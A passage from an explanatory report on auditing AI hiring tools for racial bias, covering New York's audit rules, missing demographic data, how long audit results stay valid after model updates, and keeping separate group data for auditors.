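New York City gives more specific instructions. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces Local Law 144, tells employers to base audits on records of real decisions, but they may use test data if they have too few records. The department sets no standards for test data, though the published summary must explain where they came from. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a direct financial interest in either.

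Employers may also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. The worked example in the city's rules pools data on 1,390 men and 1,181 women and gives an impact ratio of 0.979. Pooling gives a more precise figure but can hide what one employer does. If the hotel selects 30 percent of White applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, and another company of the same size does the reverse, each has a ratio of 0.67 but the pooled ratio is 1.

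For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Most used real decisions, but at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Results from such data can't show how the tools treat real people. One auditor judged whether tools had "passed", and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

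The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *A* people in a group applied, *S* of them were selected, and *x* other applicants' race is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

*S* / (*A* + *x*) and (*S* + *x*) / (*A* + *x*)

Suppose the hotel selected 20 of the 100 applicants it knows are Black, and another 50 applicants left the question blank. The selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 20/150 (13 percent) to 70/150 (47 percent). If the White rate is 30 percent, the impact ratio is between 0.44 and 1.56, a range too wide to be useful.

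If everyone who left the demographic question blank belonged to the same group, 70 percent of the impact ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline. That assumption is deliberately extreme. When the team assumed instead that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

### How long the evidence lasts

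A correspondence audit of a debiased model applies only to the version and prompt tested. Gao and colleagues found opposite racial gaps in OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models, so using an audit of the 2023 model to predict the gap in the 2024 model would have given even the wrong direction. A vendor that relies on in-model debiasing therefore has to repeat the audit after every update, including updates by the company that supplies the underlying model.

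The boundary in an isolated system survives such updates, because the condition for redaction doesn't depend on the scoring model. But the hotel has to check the boundary again when any of these things change:

- **The application form:** a new question about community activities could bring in proxies that the redactor has never had to handle.
- **The redactor:** if it is a language model, an update might make it miss names that it used to catch.
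- **The scoring model's access:** a new search tool or shared memory could let it find the original application.

Leakage results can go out of date even if the system doesn't change, because somebody may build a classifier that is better at predicting the protected attribute. Selection rates depend on both the model and who applies, so neither defence keeps them constant.

New York's rules let an employer rely on an audit for a year, so an audit from January could apparently still satisfy the law in December even if the vendor had replaced the model in March. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 counterpart for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a change in the results reflected a change in the tool. Some employers or auditors had also overwritten the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The hotel could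 avoid these problems by recording the model version, prompt, settings and date with every result, and by keeping old results.

### When nobody knows who the applicants are

Hiding race can also remove the evidence needed to check for discrimination. Mukherjee and Chang make this argument about shoppers who buy through anonymous AI agents. A shopper who alleges disparate treatment usually needs a comparator, a similar customer of another race whom the shop treated better. A disparate-impact claim needs outcomes for each racial group. A shop that sees only anonymous agents has neither kind of evidence.

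Before trial, American courts dismiss complaints that don't allege specific facts. Plaintiffs often need the defendant's records to learn those facts, but they can get the records only if the court lets the case proceed, a circular problem that Mukherjee and Chang describe.

If anonymity is complete, losing evidence of disparate treatment may not matter much, since a shop that can't infer a customer's race can't treat that customer worse because of it. The loss is more serious when anonymity is incomplete. Robinson's redacted file may still mention her choir and preserve her turns of phrase, from which a model could infer her race. If the hotel has also deleted every record of its applicants' race, the regulator will have too little information to detect any resulting discrimination.

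The hotel would also have trouble defending itself, even if it had done nothing wrong. If Robinson alleged that it rejected Black applicants more often, the hotel could show that the model never received her name, but not that selection rates were equal across racial groups.

American agencies are now collecting less data on race, sex and disability. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 employees have had to report to the EEOC the race and sex of their workers in each job category. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (Hsu, 2026) reported on December 8 that the commission had voted 2–1 to end the collection. Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* describes an August 2026 rule under which federal contractors no longer have to invite applicants and employees to disclose disabilities on a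 government form.

In its July proposal, the EEOC (2026) argued that making every large employer classify its workers by race, even when there is no allegation against the employer, may violate the Constitution. It also argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to make their numbers look better. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting the data as useful for disparate-impact purposes.

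The employer reports were never good evidence about hiring software, because they counted employees and not applicants. They could show that a hotel employed few Black receptionists, but not whether its model had rejected the Black people who applied. The EEOC says it will still request relevant records when it investigates a particular complaint. But the proposal would also end the duty to keep the records on which the reports were based, and an employer that stops asking about race will have little to hand over.

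### Keeping group data for auditors

The usual reply to this paradox is that the hotel can know its applicants' race without telling the model. It could set up a separate store of group data:

1. Applicants answer optional questions about race and sex on a separate page, and the software saves the answers under a random number.
2. Neither the scoring model nor the hiring managers can open the store, or the table that links its numbers to applications.
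3. An auditor combines the answers with the decisions and the saved inputs, and reports only totals.
4. The store logs every attempt to open it.

The auditor can use this store to calculate impact ratios and train classifiers to test for leakage, while the access logs still support the claim that the model never received anyone's race. Sharma's feature adjuster relies on a similar separation. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that providers of shopping agents could keep audit trails and release them only with a judge's authorisation.

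Applicants may not answer the questions, especially if they don't believe the promise of separation. An employer could fill the gaps by estimating race from surnames and addresses, as American lenders usually do. New York doesn't allow this in its bias audits, and there is a good statistical reason for caution. Suppose the estimates are right for 80 percent of applicants in two equal-sized groups, and the errors have nothing to do with who is selected. With true selection rates of 30 and 20 percent, the auditor would see

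- 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 percent for applicants labelled White
- 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 percent for applicants labelled Black

The impact ratio would appear to be 0.79 instead of 0.67. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this, but real errors may be more complicated. Surnames and addresses may identify Black applicants from segregated neighbourhoods more reliably than other Black applicants, and the model may treat the two groups differently.

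The store also creates risks for the people whose data it holds. A total can reveal an individual if only one applicant belongs to a group, so the auditor should leave out or combine very small groups. New York lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which helps protect their members' privacy but leaves them without evidence about their treatment. A thief or a careless administrator could also link the answers back to names. Deleting the answers sooner would reduce that risk but shorten the period in which anyone could investigate a complaint.

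Employers also have reason to hesitate because good records may prove a case against them. They can withhold the results of their own tests from plaintiffs if a court accepts that legal privilege covers the tests, as happened with Workday's bias-testing data. A store that only the hotel's lawyers can use might help the hotel improve its model, but it wouldn't give Robinson or a regulator any evidence. An independent auditor would need access to the store, and the hotel would have to agree to publish the totals before seeing them.
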